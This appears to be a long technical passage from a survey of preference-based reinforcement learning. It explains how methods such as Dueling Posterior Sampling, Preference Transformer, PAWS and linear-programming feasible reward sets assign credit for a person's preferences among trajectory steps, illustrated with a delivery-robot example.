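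Wirth's chess work used this approach. An annotator who marks a position as winning for White has already considered the rest of the game, so the algorithm does not have to divide a verdict on the whole game among individual positions. Annotators also mark individual moves, but a move marked as brilliant may still lead to a poor position if it was the only way to avoid immediate defeat. Wirth therefore compared marked moves only when they started from the same position.

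Besides asking more of the person, a value-based utility is hard to reuse elsewhere, because long-run values change with the environment and the policy.

A return-based utility avoids the problem by scoring the whole trajectory without dividing the score among steps. Riad Akrour and colleagues, for example, grouped similar states into clusters and described a trajectory by the share of its states in each cluster. If two of a trajectory's ten states are in a cluster, the share is 0.2. Adding one state outside the cluster lowers the share to about 0.18, but in a trajectory of 100 states it would barely change the share. The effect of a step depends on the trajectory's length, so no fixed reward for the step can reproduce it.

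This freedom is useful when what the person wants concerns the whole trajectory, but the designer usually has to invent features for each task. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also expect a reward at each step, so designers often search directly for policies whose complete trajectories score well.

A reward-based utility makes the score of a trajectory a sum over its steps:

U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + …

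The function that scores each step can be as complicated as the designer likes, even a deep network, as long as the step scores are added together. The methods that Wirth and colleagues surveyed in 2017 did not discount later steps, so that the person would not have to think about discounting. The step scores work with standard algorithms and carry over to other environments, but the additive assumption has to be true of the person. It also still leaves the four unknowns in the groceries example, which the designer can separate only with more answers or a further assumption.

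### Spreading a verdict over shared states

The method of Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues takes each action in a state, follows a policy from there, and compares the resulting trajectories. It attributes each preference only to the first actions, which discards everything the trajectories might reveal about later choices. Wirth and Fürnkranz extended the method to every state that both trajectories visit and where they take different actions, so each comparison produces several action preferences.

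Wirth derives how strong these preferences should be. Suppose two trajectories share k such states. In some of them, which he calls decisive, the preferred trajectory took the better action. He assumes that each shared state has an even chance of being decisive before the person answers, and that the chance of her preferring a trajectory is the fraction of shared states in which it took the better action. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that any particular shared state was decisive:

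(k + 1) / (2k).

With one shared state, the probability is 1, so the action taken there gets all the credit. With two shared states it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55, which is only slightly better than guessing.

In the groceries example, both trips pass through the depot and the junction, so k is 2. After the owner's first answer, the method gives a probability of 0.75 that p is better than r, and the same for q over s. Her second answer again gives 0.75 for p over r, but only 0.25 for q over s. The averages are 0.75 for p over r and 0.5 for q over s, so p ranks above r and the streets tie, as in the least-squares fit. But the probability that p is better never rises above 0.75, even though the two inequalities prove that it is if she makes no mistakes.

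The method also assumes that the robot behaves optimally outside the shared states, since otherwise its behavior there could explain the verdict. Nobody knows the optimal policy yet, so the robot follows its current best one. When it reaches a state it visited in an earlier trajectory from the same round, it tries a different action to create a useful comparison.

A variant assumes that every step contributes about equally to the return. Suppose the rewards are positive, and the preferred trajectory has 80 per cent of its steps left after a shared state while the other has 50 per cent left. If the two complete trajectories were about equally good, the steps after that state would be worth about 1.6 times as much in the preferred one. The person's choice implies that the preferred trajectory is better by some unknown factor, so Wirth treats 1.6 as a cautious estimate. The assumption suits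 tasks such as finding the shortest path, where each step carries the same penalty.

Wirth tested both versions on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a two-part pendulum. The simulated judge compared discounted returns. The new versions learned the pole and car tasks with only enough preferences for one round of the algorithm by Fürnkranz and colleagues, which needs at least 300 per round in its published set-up.

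The equal-contribution version learned all three tasks with one preference per round. The probabilistic version needed 15 per round for the pole and 45 for the pendulum. But each task has a constant reward or penalty per step, which favours the equal-contribution version, so Wirth also tried a five-by-five grid with random step penalties averaging 10. When the penalties had a standard deviation of 1, the learned policy was 4.3 per cent worse than one trained on the numeric penalties. When the standard deviation was 3.33, it was 16.4 per cent worse.

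Wirth also gave the algorithm the exact ratio between the two returns, instead of only telling it which trajectory was preferred, but this improved the results only slightly. An algorithm that received a numeric reward at every step did much better on the pole task and slightly better on the car task. He concludes that the main disadvantage of preferences is probably the lack of feedback on individual steps, and that it matters less that they don't show how much better one trajectory is than another.

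### Dueling Posterior Sampling

The shared-state method handles each preference separately, so it cannot combine the inequalities that different preferences imply. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit the rewards of all steps to all the preferences at once and track how uncertain each reward is.

They assume that a trajectory's utility is the sum of its step rewards. Their theory also assumes a linear choice model,

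P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = ½ + U(τ₁) − U(τ₂),

with utilities scaled so that the difference never exceeds ½ in either direction. If the designer records an answer as ½ when the person prefers τ₁ and −½ when she prefers τ₂, the average answer equals the difference in utility. Credit assignment then becomes a linear regression of the answers on the differences in step counts.

The regression is Bayesian. Before any answers, each reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Let X be a table with one row per answer, containing the difference in step counts, and let y be the list of answers. If the noise in the answers has variance σ², the rewards given the answers have a normal distribution with

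mean = (XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance = σ²(XᵀX + σ²λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. For the owner's two answers about groceries and books, setting σ² and λ to 1 gives these results:

| | After "p then q beats r then s" | After "p then s beats r then q" as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of p | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean reward of q | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean reward of r | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Mean reward of s | −0.1 | 0 |
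| Probability that p is worth more than r | 57% | 74% |
| Probability that q is worth more than s | 57% | 50% |

The means follow the same pattern as the least-squares fits but are smaller, because the answers count as ½ and the prior pulls the rewards towards zero. The probability for p over r stays well below 100 per cent because the model allows for mistakes. After the first answer, the covariance between p and q is negative, so if p later turns out to be worth more than expected, the estimate for q will fall, because p then accounts for more of that answer.

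Each round, the algorithm draws one complete set of rewards from this distribution, and one set of transition probabilities from a similar distribution based on the moves it has observed. It computes the best policy for these, then draws again to get a second policy. The robot runs both policies, the person compares the two trajectories, and the algorithm updates its estimates. While the rewards are uncertain, the two policies often behave differently, so the robot explores. As the estimates settle, both policies approach the best one.

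Novoseller and colleagues proved a limit on the algorithm's total regret, which here means the utility that both policies lose compared with the best policy, added up over all rounds. With high probability, the expected total regret over T steps eventually grows no faster than

S √(2AT log A).

The regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, and halves when T quadruples. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The usual proofs for similar problems did not work, because they assume the algorithm learns from everything it does. Here both trajectories add to the regret, but only the difference between them provides information, so the person's answer reveals nothing if the two trajectories contain the same steps.

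The guarantee is little help in estimating how many questions a designer will need. With six states, two actions and trips of 50 steps, the formula comes to about 10√T, which is more than the largest possible loss until the person has made thousands of comparisons. The proof also covers only the linear choice model and requires a wide spread in the sampled rewards. Novoseller and colleagues used a narrower spread in their simulations because the wide one led to too much exploration.

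They tested the algorithm in three simulated settings, with 100 runs of each. The first was RiverSwim, a chain of six states where one action easily leads to a small reward, but the agent must keep choosing the other to reach a larger one. The second used random environments with ten states and five actions, and the third was the car on the hill. The algorithm performed close to one that saw the true reward at every step, and clearly better than Wirth and Fürnkranz's probabilistic shared-state method.

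That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Novoseller and colleagues measured reward during learning, and the shared-state method always takes some random actions to explore. The shared-state method also assumes that compared trajectories start in the same state, but the car started each trip in a random state.

The choice of regression model made little difference. Two alternatives used Gaussian processes, which can give similar rewards to nearby states and so need less evidence about each state. They often did best, although the regret guarantee does not cover them. In RiverSwim, most versions did better when the simulated judge made some mistakes than when it made almost none, because mistakes helped the algorithm move on from the small reward.

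### When the person knows more than the state records

All the additive methods assume that a step has the same reward whatever came before it, which applies the Markov property to the person's judgement. Wirth and colleagues warn that this assumption easily fails when the person knows more about the situation than the state includes.

Another owner might know that the cobbles on the market street break eggs. On the canal path she would rather have the robot carry groceries than books, so she prefers p then q to r then q. On the market street she would rather have it carry books, so she prefers r then s to p then s. If the state at the junction records the robot's position but not its load, each street has the same reward whatever the robot carries. Her first preference then requires u(p) > u(r) and her second requires u(r) > u(p), so no set of rewards fits both.

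A least-squares fit would give p and r the same reward, as if she didn't care which load the robot carried. The designer might also think she had answered carelessly, although she would give the same answers every time. More answers of the same kind would not help.

Recording the load in the state solves the problem. The market street can then have one reward with groceries and another with books, and a low enough reward for carrying groceries over the cobbles explains both answers. This also works for Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's collector, whose satisfaction is the logarithm of the number of coins he carries out of the maze. If the state includes the number of coins, n, the designer can give a reward of ln n for leaving and nothing for picking up a coin.

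But each addition to the state creates more unknown rewards, and therefore more questions. It also requires the designer to know what to record. An owner watching a video may notice ice that the robot cannot sense, and mark down a trip along the market street because of it. The fitted reward for that street will then depend on how often the street was icy in the videos, and the robot will avoid it too much on dry days and too little on icy ones. A return-based utility can reward combinations of load and street without changing the state, but it cannot use information that is missing from the recording.

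### Trajectories that start in different places

Even a complete state doesn't settle what a verdict is about if the two trajectories start in different places. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula for regret gives, for complete trajectories starting in states s₁ and s₂,

U(τ₁) − U(τ₂) = [V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂)] − [regret(τ₁) − regret(τ₂)].

The first bracket is zero if both start in the same state. Otherwise a good start can make up for poor decisions.

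For example, one robot starts at the depot and takes route C, which is worth 1.0 to the original owner, although route B would have been worth 1.2. Another robot starts on the far side of three rough metres and must cross them before taking route B. This robot makes no mistakes, but its trip delivers two parcels over five rough metres and is worth 2 − 5c, or 0 at c = 0.4.

The owner prefers the first trip if she compares total utility, but the second if she compares how well the robots chose. A designer who wrongly assumes that she compared totals will infer from a preference for the second trip that 2 − 5c > 1, so c is below 0.2. Back at the depot, the robot would then take route A, the worst of the three for her.

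Dueling Posterior Sampling does not require the two trajectories to start in the same state, and it succeeded on the car task with random starts. But the simulated judge in that experiment always compared total rewards, as the algorithm assumed. With real people, the designer can avoid the ambiguity by using the same starting state for both trajectories.

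## Learning which steps decided a preference

Adding up step rewards treats every moment of a clip as equally important, but people often judge by a few moments. Under the peak-end rule, for example, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. If two or three steps decided a preference, a fit that spreads the credit over the whole clip will wrongly reward or penalise the other steps. Several methods therefore estimate how much each step mattered. A preference gives very little information about this, so most of them also use another source.

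### A reward with a memory

What a person saw earlier in a clip can change how she judges a later step. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, allowed for this by giving the reward function a memory h, which changes with each step:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

U(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

The algorithm fits the rule δ, the memory's starting value and the reward r together, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance what to record. For the owner who worries about eggs on the cobbles, the memory could keep track of the robot's load from the depot to the junction, even if the state leaves it out.

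In multiple-instance learning, each label applies to a bag of items, and the algorithm must infer a label for each item. Early and colleagues treated a trajectory as the bag and its steps as the items. Their labels were numeric returns computed from a known reward, which contain more information than preferences. In one task, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state records only the agent's position. The table shows the mean squared error of three models on this task.

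| Model | Error on whole returns | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicting the return directly | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicting step rewards and adding them up | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The middle model estimates a step's reward from the change in its predicted return after that step. It predicted whole returns best, but its estimates of step rewards were almost as poor as those of the model without memory. A model can therefore predict the verdict on a whole trajectory well and still divide the credit among its steps poorly.

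### Attention over a segment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied the same idea to preferences and added a weight for each step. They scored a segment as

Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ,

where the reward r̂ₜ depends on everything up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including what happens later. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, produces a summary of the segment up to each step.
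2. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and two lists of numbers, called a query and a key.
3. Comparing one step's query with every step's key gives a set of attention weights that add up to 1.
4. The weight wₜ is the average attention that step t receives from all the steps.
5. The weighted sum replaces the ordinary return in the Bradley–Terry model, and training adjusts the rewards and weights together.

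When Kim and colleagues trained a policy, they used the rewards and dropped the weights. In effect, they treated the weights as part of how a person judges a clip, not part of what she wants.

The researchers answered 100 to 1,000 comparison questions themselves for each set of recordings. On four maze tasks with a four-legged robot, their method scored 49 on average, where 100 is expert performance. A reward with neither memory nor weights scored 20, a recurrent network with a memory but equal weights scored 24, and the true reward scored 59. On tasks with a robot arm, the differences were small. The method also taught a one-legged robot a double backflip from 300 answers. A memoryless reward failed at this because it could not count the rotations.

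### Redistributing a predicted return

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* weights steps using a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the steps so far. It counts a step as important if the world model gives it a lot of attention when predicting how the segment ends. The hope is that a person would also remember such steps.

The algorithm adds up its current reward estimates to get a predicted return Ĝ, then multiplies Ĝ by each step's share of the attention, αₜ, to get that step's target reward, αₜĜ. It then fits the reward function to the preferences while penalising the squared distance between each predicted reward and its target.

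Suppose the current estimates give route B the correct return of 1.2, and the world model gives each rough metre a share of 0.1 and each delivery a share of 0.4. The targets are then 0.12 for each rough metre and 0.48 for each delivery, while the owner's true rewards are −0.4 and 1. Attention shares are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the whole return. When a trip's return is positive, the method therefore pulls the estimated reward for rough ground above zero, and the preferences have to pull it back down.

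The method still helped in simulation. On six robot-arm tasks, its success rate during training averaged 66 per cent of that of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56 per cent for PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends. Spreading the predicted return equally over the steps did little better than PEBBLE, so the attention shares contributed to the improvement. But the shares show which steps help to predict the future, not whether those steps were good or bad. When the researchers made the penalty large enough to swamp the preferences, the agent learned nothing.

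### Weights from an expert's demonstration

A demonstration gives another clue about which steps matter. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare each step of a judged segment with the steps in an expert's demonstration and find the closest match. If dₜ is the distance to that match, the weight of step t is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/T) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/T),

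where T is a setting called the temperature. The weighted sum of rewards then goes into the Bradley–Terry model, as in Preference Transformer, but the weights are fixed before training begins. For a segment of three steps at distances 0, 0.7 and 1.4, a temperature of 0.7 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and an infinite temperature gives one third each.

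Gao and colleagues were trying to correct a fault in ordinary reward models. On a task where a robot arm closes a box, a standard model gave almost the same reward to every step of a segment, while the true reward varied widely. The logistic loss depends only on the gap between two segments' total rewards, so it doesn't favour putting the reward on the steps that matter. Gao and colleagues also blame this loss, but they say it stops separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher, when in fact it keeps falling as the gap widens.

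They tested the method on eight Meta-World tasks with one expert demonstration and either 100 or 200 preferences. The table shows percentage success rates, averaged over five runs. The equal-weight model is the same reward model without the search.

| Task | Equal weights, 100 | Search-based, 100 | Equal weights, 200 | Search-based, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 32.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 63.2 |
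| Close a box | 1.6 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 41.2 |
| Sweep an object | 40.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 74.8 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32.4 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Pull a handle | 30.0 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 59.0 |
| Turn a dial | 34.0 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| Open a drawer | 92.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 98.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 45.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 68.7 |

Preference Transformer averaged 34 per cent with 100 preferences and 39 per cent with 200, less than the equal-weight model. Learning weights from so few answers seems too hard. The best competing method without a demonstration, which learns from ranked lists of segments, averaged 54 and 56 per cent and was better at pulling the handle. Standard deviations between runs were often above 10 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

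The extra demonstration doesn't explain the gains by itself. A robot that imitated it closed the box in 17.6 per cent of attempts, and one rewarded for staying close to it did so in 0.4 per cent. Using 200 preferences, Gao and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 2 and infinity, and 0.7 worked best. Performance fell as the temperature rose above 0.7, and infinity, which makes all the weights equal, was clearly worse than the others.

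How an algorithm uses the weights matters too. Gao and colleagues put the same weights into the redistribution step from Hindsight PRIOR, which sets a target reward for each step. With 200 preferences, this version swept the object successfully in 36.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.8 per cent for the weighted sum. They suggest that the penalty for missing the targets conflicts with the preference loss.

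But closeness to an expert is a doubtful measure of a step's importance. Suppose the delivery robot tips over halfway along a route and the owner rejects the clip for that reason. The expert never tipped over, so the fall is far from every demonstrated step and gets a low weight. The fit will then attribute most of the rejection to the ordinary driving before the fall.

### Updating the policy with whole segments

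Taranovic and colleagues see the problem as a mismatch between training and use. The preferences constrain only the total score of a segment, but most algorithms then ask the fitted function about single steps, where its values may be almost arbitrary. Their method, PAWS, avoids asking that question:

1. It fits an advantage function to the preferences, so that A(σ), the sum of the advantages in segment σ, predicts which segment the person prefers.
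2. It gives each recorded segment the weight exp(A(σ)/η), where η controls how strongly the method favours the best segments.
3. It trains the policy to imitate every action in a segment with that segment's weight.

Take the groceries example after the owner's first answer, when she has preferred groceries by the canal path to books by the market street. With η = 2, one set of scores that fits her answer gives these weights:

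| Step | Fitted score | Weight from the step | Weight from the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load groceries | 3 | 4.48 | 2.72 |
| Take the canal path | −1 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| Load books | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the market street | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the recordings contain both trips equally often and the state at the junction doesn't record the load, the step weights produce a policy that takes the canal path 38 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the segment weights. The step-based policy usually avoids the canal because of a negative score that her answer didn't justify. The segment-based policy copies the trip she preferred, but it would copy the canal path even if she disliked it.

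The designer chooses η by deciding how many segments should effectively count. For weights wᵢ, this number is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². It equals the number of segments when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single segment dominates. Taranovic and colleagues set it to 10 per cent of the segments on Meta-World. In tests on three Meta-World tasks, that setting was best with 500 preferences, but a larger share worked better with 50.

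They then compared segment updates with step updates, testing each with two kinds of advantage function, a small network and a transformer. The table gives average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks.

| Preferences | Segment update, small network | Segment update, transformer | Step update, small network | Step update, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 52 | 40 | 44 |
| 500 | 78 | 78 | 67 | 63 |

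With 50 preferences, both step updates did worse than plain imitation, which ignores the preferences. In another test, the researchers fitted the advantage function to 500 preferences between 64-step segments, then updated the policy with shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78.2 per cent with 64 steps to 75.8 with 32, 69.9 with 16 and 64.3 with 8. Whole segments also worked better on four walking and hopping robots. The better version of PAWS beat every other method on all four, with both 50 and 500 preferences.

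The recordings suited this approach because each segment came from a single policy, skilled or unskilled, so a good segment usually contained good actions throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weights for single actions would probably work better if segments mixed good and bad actions, as when a skilled operator makes one slip.

A method can skip the reward function and still weight every step equally. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) predict a preference between trajectories from the probability the policy gives each one. That probability is the product of its action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which every step has the same weight.

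### One verdict on a whole response

When developers of language models treat a whole response as a single step, they don't need to divide a preference among steps. But a model writes its response in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training has to change the probability of each one. GRPO, a common algorithm, generates several responses to the same prompt, compares each response's score with the group average, and applies the result equally to every token in that response.

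Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often rewarding solutions by their final answer credits the wrong reasoning. They separately judged each step in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from a model with 8 billion parameters. In solutions with a correct final answer, training would have rewarded 350 wrong steps out of 1,928 (18.2 per cent). Half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with an incorrect answer, training would have penalised 1,622 correct steps out of 3,252 (49.9 per cent).

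These verdicts were about correctness, but a single preference score misplaces credit in the same way. Some of the misplaced credit cancels out over many samples, because a correct step that appears in both good and bad solutions is both rewarded and penalized. But a wrong step that usually leads to a correct answer will keep being rewarded. In 18 solutions, every step passed but the final answer was wrong, which suggests that the step judge missed some mistakes.

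Xie and colleagues address this by collecting more detailed feedback. Each problem has a list of criteria, and a language model decides which ones a solution meets and which step each one concerns. The algorithm compares the score for each step with scores for the same step in other solutions, then adds the result to the usual signal from the final answer. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 3.57 points over a method that merges the criteria into one score per response. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the gain was 2.75 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the share of responses with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5 to 46.7 per cent.

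Step feedback does not always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways to reward intermediate steps, including scores from a language model and checks on intermediate values. None gave a useful learning signal on either dataset for any of the three model sizes. Rewards that made sense for linear algebra differed greatly from those that made sense for logical inference. Xie and colleagues' criteria are written for each problem, which may be why they fared better.

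Other methods try to divide the single score without new feedback. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits a response's preference reward among its sentences, then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. A network learns the token shares during policy training, guided by what improves the policy rather than by token labels. An earlier method, RED, scores the response up to each token and credits the token with the change in score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients to estimate how useful an update at each token would be.

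RED's calculation resembles the middle model in the treasure task, which predicted returns well but step rewards badly. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found a similar weakness in language models. In two worked examples, a reward model trained only on final outcomes gave intermediate steps erratic scores that had little relation to whether the steps were correct.

### Do the weights show what people noticed?

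A weight that helps a robot learn may have nothing to do with what the person noticed. This matters for some purposes, including finding c. Suppose the delivery robot's owner gives answers that fit c = 0.2 when every step counts equally. Her true c may be 0.2, in which case route A is best for her. Or it may be 0.4, and she gives rough metres only half as much attention as deliveries because rough ground is dull to watch, in which case route B is best. Her answers would be the same in both cases, because they depend only on each step's weight multiplied by its reward.

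Much of the evidence for weighting steps comes from simulated judges, whose attention is known. The judge in the Hindsight PRIOR experiments added up the true rewards, counting every step equally. The method still beat PEBBLE, so its advantage cannot have come from matching the judge's attention. Kim and colleagues also ran their maze tasks with a simulated judge of this kind. Preference Transformer scored 50 and the memoryless reward scored 26. They suggest that using history made Preference Transformer's reward easier to learn from.

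The results for PAWS also show that a policy can do well without accurately identifying which steps mattered. Taranovic and colleagues ranked the actions within each segment twice, once by their probability under the learned policy and once by their probability under the expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.22 for policies trained with segment updates and 0.05 for those trained with step updates, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The policies trained with segment updates still succeeded in most attempts.

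Some evidence suggests that the weights capture something about people. On walking and hopping tasks with simulated answers, Preference Transformer had no clear advantage. It and the memoryless reward both scored 80, while the recurrent network scored 86. With human answers, Preference Transformer scored 84, the memoryless reward 62 and the recurrent network 71. But much of its lead over the memoryless reward came from one set of recordings, and the models differed in more than their weights. Gao and colleagues also used human answers, 200 for each of two tasks. Their method closed the box in 56.4 per cent of attempts, and Preference Transformer did so in 19.2 per cent. They take this as a sign that a few key states drive human preferences, but they did not report results for an equal-weight version with the same answers, so the weights may not be the reason for the difference.

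Kim and colleagues also plotted their weights for two maze segments. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal in one segment and when it flipped over in the other. Viewers might well notice these moments, but nobody asked them whether they did. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* shows a similar example from a video game, where the world model's attention fell on the point from which the character jumped. It acknowledges that people may differ on which states they find important.

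Researchers could test the weights directly by asking people to mark the moment that decided their answer, or by tracking their eyes while they watch. They could also change a high-weight step, show the clip again and see whether the person changes her mind more often than when they change a low-weight step. Another option is to give simulated judges uneven attention on purpose and check whether the method recovers it. Early and colleagues did something like this for memory. In the treasure task, they knew whether the agent held the key, and they found that the learned memory took clearly different values with and without it.

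## Computing the set of utility functions that fit the answers

From the owner's first two answers, the fitting methods gave values of c as different as 1/3 and 0.52. The alternative is to keep every function that fits. Each piece of feedback is true of some utility functions and false of others. If Rᵢ is the set of functions for which the i-th piece is true, the feasible set is the intersection

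R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Lazzati and Metelli define the set this way for any mixture of feedback, including unusual statements such as "this step is worth 80 per cent of that whole trip". New feedback can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If every statement is true, the owner's real utility function remains in the set.

### The shape of the set

With a linear utility function and error-free answers, each comparison gives the inequality

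w · (ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)) ≥ 0,

where ψ is again the list of a trajectory's feature totals. The weights that satisfy it fill one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe the intersection of these half-spaces as a cone, because if some weights fit the answers, so does any positive multiple of them.

For the owner's two answers, the inequalities are

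4m − p ≥ 0 and p − 2m ≥ 0,

where p is the value of a parcel and m the cost of a rough metre. On a graph with p along the bottom and m up the side, they leave a wedge between the lines m = 0.25p and m = 0.5p. Every ray from the origin inside the wedge is one value of c.

To turn the cone into a bounded set, the designer has to fix the scale. Setting p to 1 reduces the wedge to a line segment and leaves only c unknown. The two answers then narrow the range of c from between 0 and 1 to between 0.25 and 0.5. If nobody knows whether the owner likes parcels, the designer can instead limit every weight to between −1 and 1. The feasible set is then a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides.

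The designer can describe a polytope by its corners when there are two features, but with 30 features the box alone has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. So in practice the designer stores the inequalities, one per answer, and calculates from those.

### Two linear programs

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equalities and inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of unknowns. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that comparisons and demonstrations can both be expressed in this form, so one program can handle both.

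The designer first needs to know whether any utility function fits. It isn't enough to look for weights that satisfy all the inequalities, because p = 0 and m = 0 always do. A better test looks for the largest margin t by which some weights satisfy every answer:

maximise t

subject to w · (ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)) ≥ t for every answer, and −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every weight.

If the largest t is positive, the answers are consistent. If it is zero, no weights satisfy every answer strictly. For the owner's two answers, the largest t is 1/3, at p = 1 and m = 1/3.

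The designer can then find out what the set implies about any two trajectories, by minimising and maximising

w · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂))

over the feasible set. The table gives the results for the robot with p fixed at 1. It includes a new route D, which delivers four parcels over six rough metres and which the owner has never seen.

| Difference in utility | Formula | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
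| B minus A | 4c − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B minus C | 1 − 2c | 0 | 0.5 |
| C minus A | 6c − 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| D minus B | 2 − 4c | 0 | 1 |

Her answers don't determine whether she prefers C to A, because the difference in utility between them could be positive or negative. But they do show that D is at least as good as B for her, so the designer doesn't need to ask her to compare those two. Finding each bound on a utility difference means solving one optimization problem, with one unknown per feature and one inequality per answer. Minimizing and maximizing a single weight under the same inequalities gives the range of that weight.

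Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use programs of this kind in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, where a language model judges trajectories for tasks such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. They require the preferred trajectory to have a higher utility by at least a small tolerance, treat a tie as an equality and limit the sum of the absolute weights. They also calculate the smallest and largest difference in utility between a pair of trajectories across the remaining functions. If both have the same sign, every remaining function gives the same order, so another answer about that pair would add nothing.

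### Demonstrations as optimality constraints

A comparison involves two known trajectories, whereas an optimal demonstration has to beat every policy the expert could have followed. Even a small environment has too many policies to list. Kim and colleagues avoid listing them by adding one unknown number v(s) for each state and requiring

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state s and action a,

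where s′ is the next state. Any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as high as the best return available from each state. The designer then adds one equation,

E[v(s₀)] = expected return of the expert's policy,

where the average on the left is over starting states. The left side is at least the best possible return, and the right side is what the expert gets. They can be equal only if the expert is optimal. Both conditions are linear in r and v together, so the rewards that fit a demonstration also form a polytope.

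In the example of the owner's drive along B, the three routes are three actions at the depot, which has value v. The conditions are v ≥ 3 − 6c, v ≥ 2 − 2c, v ≥ 1 and v = 2 − 2c. Substituting the last into the others gives 0.25 ≤ c ≤ 0.5, the same interval as before.

Without a restriction to a few features, the set is much larger. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for it. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has the form

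rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − Aₕ(s, a),

where h is the step number, V is any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step, and A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. The V terms are potential shaping, which demonstrations cannot detect. The A terms are penalties of unknown size for the actions she avoids. The formula therefore leaves one free number for every state at every step and another for every action she never takes, apart from a limit on the size of the rewards.

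The zero reward still fits, so Kim and colleagues use another linear program to choose the reward with the largest gap in return between the expert and a policy that acts at random. They can also intersect the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations with the set that fit the comparisons.

The experiments used random environments with ten states and two actions, where the better action earned 1.0 and the worse one 0.9. Given only demonstrations, the linear program generally produced better behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method. Adding comparisons between trajectories improved it further, and comparisons that included how much better one trajectory was helped more. In a separate test with comparisons alone, its error fell faster than that of a method based on the Bradley–Terry model. However, the simulated judge in that test never made a mistake, as the linear program assumes, whereas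 the Bradley–Terry model assumes that judges sometimes err.

### How much data the estimate needs

These calculations assume that the designer knows how the environment behaves and what the expert does in every state. Usually both have to be estimated from samples, so the estimated set will differ from the true one. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) began a line of research on how errors in these two estimates affect the recovered rewards. Most earlier researchers had looked for ways to choose one reward from the set.

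To measure the error, Metelli and colleagues take each reward in either set, find the closest reward in the other set and record the largest such distance. They proved that to get this distance below ε with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)),

for S states, A actions and H steps. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formula comes to about four billion, before a constant factor that the formula leaves out. Halving ε multiplies the number by four, and for large S doubling the number of states does too.

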